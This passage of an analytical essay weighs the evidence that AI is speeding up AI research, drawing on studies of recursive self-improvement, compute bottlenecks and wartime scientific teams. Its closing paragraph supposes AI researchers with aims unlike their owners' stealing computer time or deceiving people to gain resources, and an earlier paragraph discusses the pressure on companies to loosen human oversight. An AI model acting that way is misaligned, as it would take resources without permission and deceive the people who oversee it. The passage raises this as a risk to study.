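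Both estimates depend on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. If that ratio changed much over ten years, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the findings as inconclusive.

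Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. From past trends they estimated that doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms, and that gaining one point on the index requires algorithms to be about 15 per cent more efficient. Progress would therefore keep accelerating if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

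The actual figure seems to be lower. In early 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave almost no benefit, so each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent on average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate was probably too high, which would make the true figure lower still. But they also think the benefit per point is rising, so the latest few points could have added much more than the average.

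Tadepalli argues that an acceleration can sustain itself only if AI becomes able to do a larger share of research tasks and also does more work with each unit of compute. If AI can't do certain tasks, the people who do them will eventually delay everything else. If AI can do every task but its efficiency stays the same, a fixed amount of compute will run only a fixed number of artificial researchers.

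Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of plausible values for the unknown quantities, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading that share as a probability. Efficiency was usually the weaker condition. In his central estimate, each doubling of research effort made AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure, so 49 per cent may be too high.

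### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

In 2026 AI made its most dramatic progress in mathematics, a field that needs little besides thought. AI models disproved the Jacobian conjecture and answered an important question in quantum cryptography, and Smith writes that the many problems Paul Erdős left behind have become almost trivial for the best models. Mathematicians can check a proof on paper or with a computer program, without waiting for an experiment.

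Better thinking can save a lot of laboratory work in protein design, but somebody still has to do the final tests. If one in ten of an AI model's protein designs attaches to its target, a laboratory has to make and test about ten to find one that works. With a better model that was right half the time, it would have to test about two.

AI research lies somewhere in between, and the best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending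 on how METR analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the recent speed-up to help from AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half. His formula makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a version of the σ = 1 case. With compute fixed, a company would need 3.5 times as much research labour to double its rate of progress. If it also doubled its compute, twice the labour would be enough. Companies have good reason to buy more compute when their researchers become more productive, so people can easily credit AI with progress that came partly from the extra experiments this compute allowed.

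The amount of code engineers write can exaggerate AI's contribution in a similar way. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined why this need not make research eight times as fast. Suppose coding takes half a researcher's time and every project also needs a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding would then only double the number of projects. If people write far more than twice as much code, much of it probably goes into ideas they would not have thought worth testing before.

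METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view but accepts that bottlenecks could still appear. That reservation seems important, because a shortage of one resource often goes unnoticed until another becomes plentiful. Bletchley, for example, did not need hundreds of typists until its mathematicians could break the ciphers.

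AI companies rarely publish data that would help outsiders measure a speed-up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released some in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which shows the company's pretraining loss over time. The loss measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training, before a second stage teaches it to do things like write code. It has fallen at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a fall could come from better algorithms, better data or more compute, so the curve alone can't show how much AI researchers contributed. Experiments seem to use most research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs.

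AI models have also shown weaknesses in the judgement that research requires. In 2026 Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra described four attempts to have AI do research on its own. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses both in carrying out ideas and in taste, the ability to come up with good ones. The Nobel laureates whom Harriet Zuckerman interviewed said this kind of judgement was the main thing they had learned from their teachers.

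Anthropic has more encouraging results for a narrower skill, making individual research decisions. In its comparison with people, the models it released in 2025 did better half the time, and one from April 2026 did better 64 per cent of the time. Choosing the next step is easier than planning and judging a whole project, so these results don't contradict Trehan and Chopra's findings, but they do suggest that the weaknesses may not last. The failings of today's models are also weak evidence of what the geniuses Amodei described could do.

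### Where the comparison with human groups fails

In some ways the human record probably understates what AI researchers could do. A university that hired a star scientist usually took one from another university, whereas a new copy of an AI researcher can add to the world's total. A company could also keep a saved copy of its best researcher, so it would not lose that researcher for decades, as German departments lost theirs after 1933.

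AI researchers also don't need a long apprenticeship. The physicists who joined the MIT Radiation Laboratory were already among the best in the country, but most still had to learn radar engineering. An AI company can train one model in a new skill and then run as many copies as it has compute for.

Speed may be even more useful than numbers. When each step of a problem depends on the one before, a hundred researchers can't solve it a hundred times as fast as one, but a single researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast can, provided that all the steps are thinking. Göttingen's physicists took about five months to get from Heisenberg's breakthrough on Helgoland to the three-man paper. The experimental data they needed already existed, so at a hundred times their speed it would have taken about a day and a half.

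Other differences make the human cases too optimistic a guide. Copies of an AI model run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, whereas human scientists don't need laboratory equipment to think. Unless a company buys more chips, each extra AI researcher leaves less compute for testing ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Copies of a model are also likely to repeat one another's mistakes, so a million of them would be less varied than a million scientists.

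Trust could be a bottleneck too. The US Army let the scientists at Los Alamos talk freely because it thought it could rely on nearly all of them. AI companies can't yet be sure that their models will behave as intended. Kaplan argues that this uncertainty means companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

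Human oversight would slow the work down a great deal. Suppose human checking takes up 5 per cent of a project's original working time and can't be sped up. The project then can't go more than 20 times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. That delay may well be worth accepting, but it would put pressure on companies to check less, especially if they thought a rival was doing so.

### Getting round a bottleneck

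Amodei expects shortages of equipment to limit superhuman researchers severely at first and less over time, as they find ways around them. The wartime groups did this repeatedly. Bletchley's codebreakers needed only a fraction of the machine time once they noticed how the U-boats set their fourth rotor for weather reports. At Los Alamos, von Neumann argued for implosion partly because it would need less fissile material than the gun design.

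AI researchers could save compute in the same way, by learning more from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the full size gave equally reliable results, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a one-off improvement of this kind does not change whether progress can keep accelerating. The methods would have to keep improving as the models grew.

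Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to become difficult. Some of the most important improvements in AI have helped large models much more than small ones, so small experiments might miss them. Other improvements have a natural limit. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Progress could then come in spurts, as AI quickly makes the improvements that are easy to test and slows down when only the others remain.

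The other way round a bottleneck is to get more of whatever is scarce. An AI company can sell its models' work and spend the money on chips to run more copies and more experiments. This is already happening, and Cunningham and colleagues think it could help sustain an acceleration that better algorithms could not sustain alone. But adding chips this way is much slower than copying a model. Even with General Groves's wartime priority, Hanford's first full-size reactor started up nearly two years after President Roosevelt approved the full programme.

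The Soviet Union is an even better comparison, because its spies obtained a working design for the bomb and it still took until 1949 to build one. Similarly, AI researchers might design an excellent chip factory in an afternoon, but people would have to build it, at least until there were enough capable robots. People can also block construction, as when local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

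AI researchers that did not share their owners' aims might try to get resources without permission, by stealing computer time or deceiving people into helping them. This is one reason to take such a group seriously even if the need for factories and experiments would slow its legitimate research. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a government should regard a country of geniuses in a data centre as possibly "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. The human groups offer little guidance on this risk because, although Klaus Fuchs gave away the design of the bomb, no laboratory had to worry that most of its scientists were secretly working for someone else.
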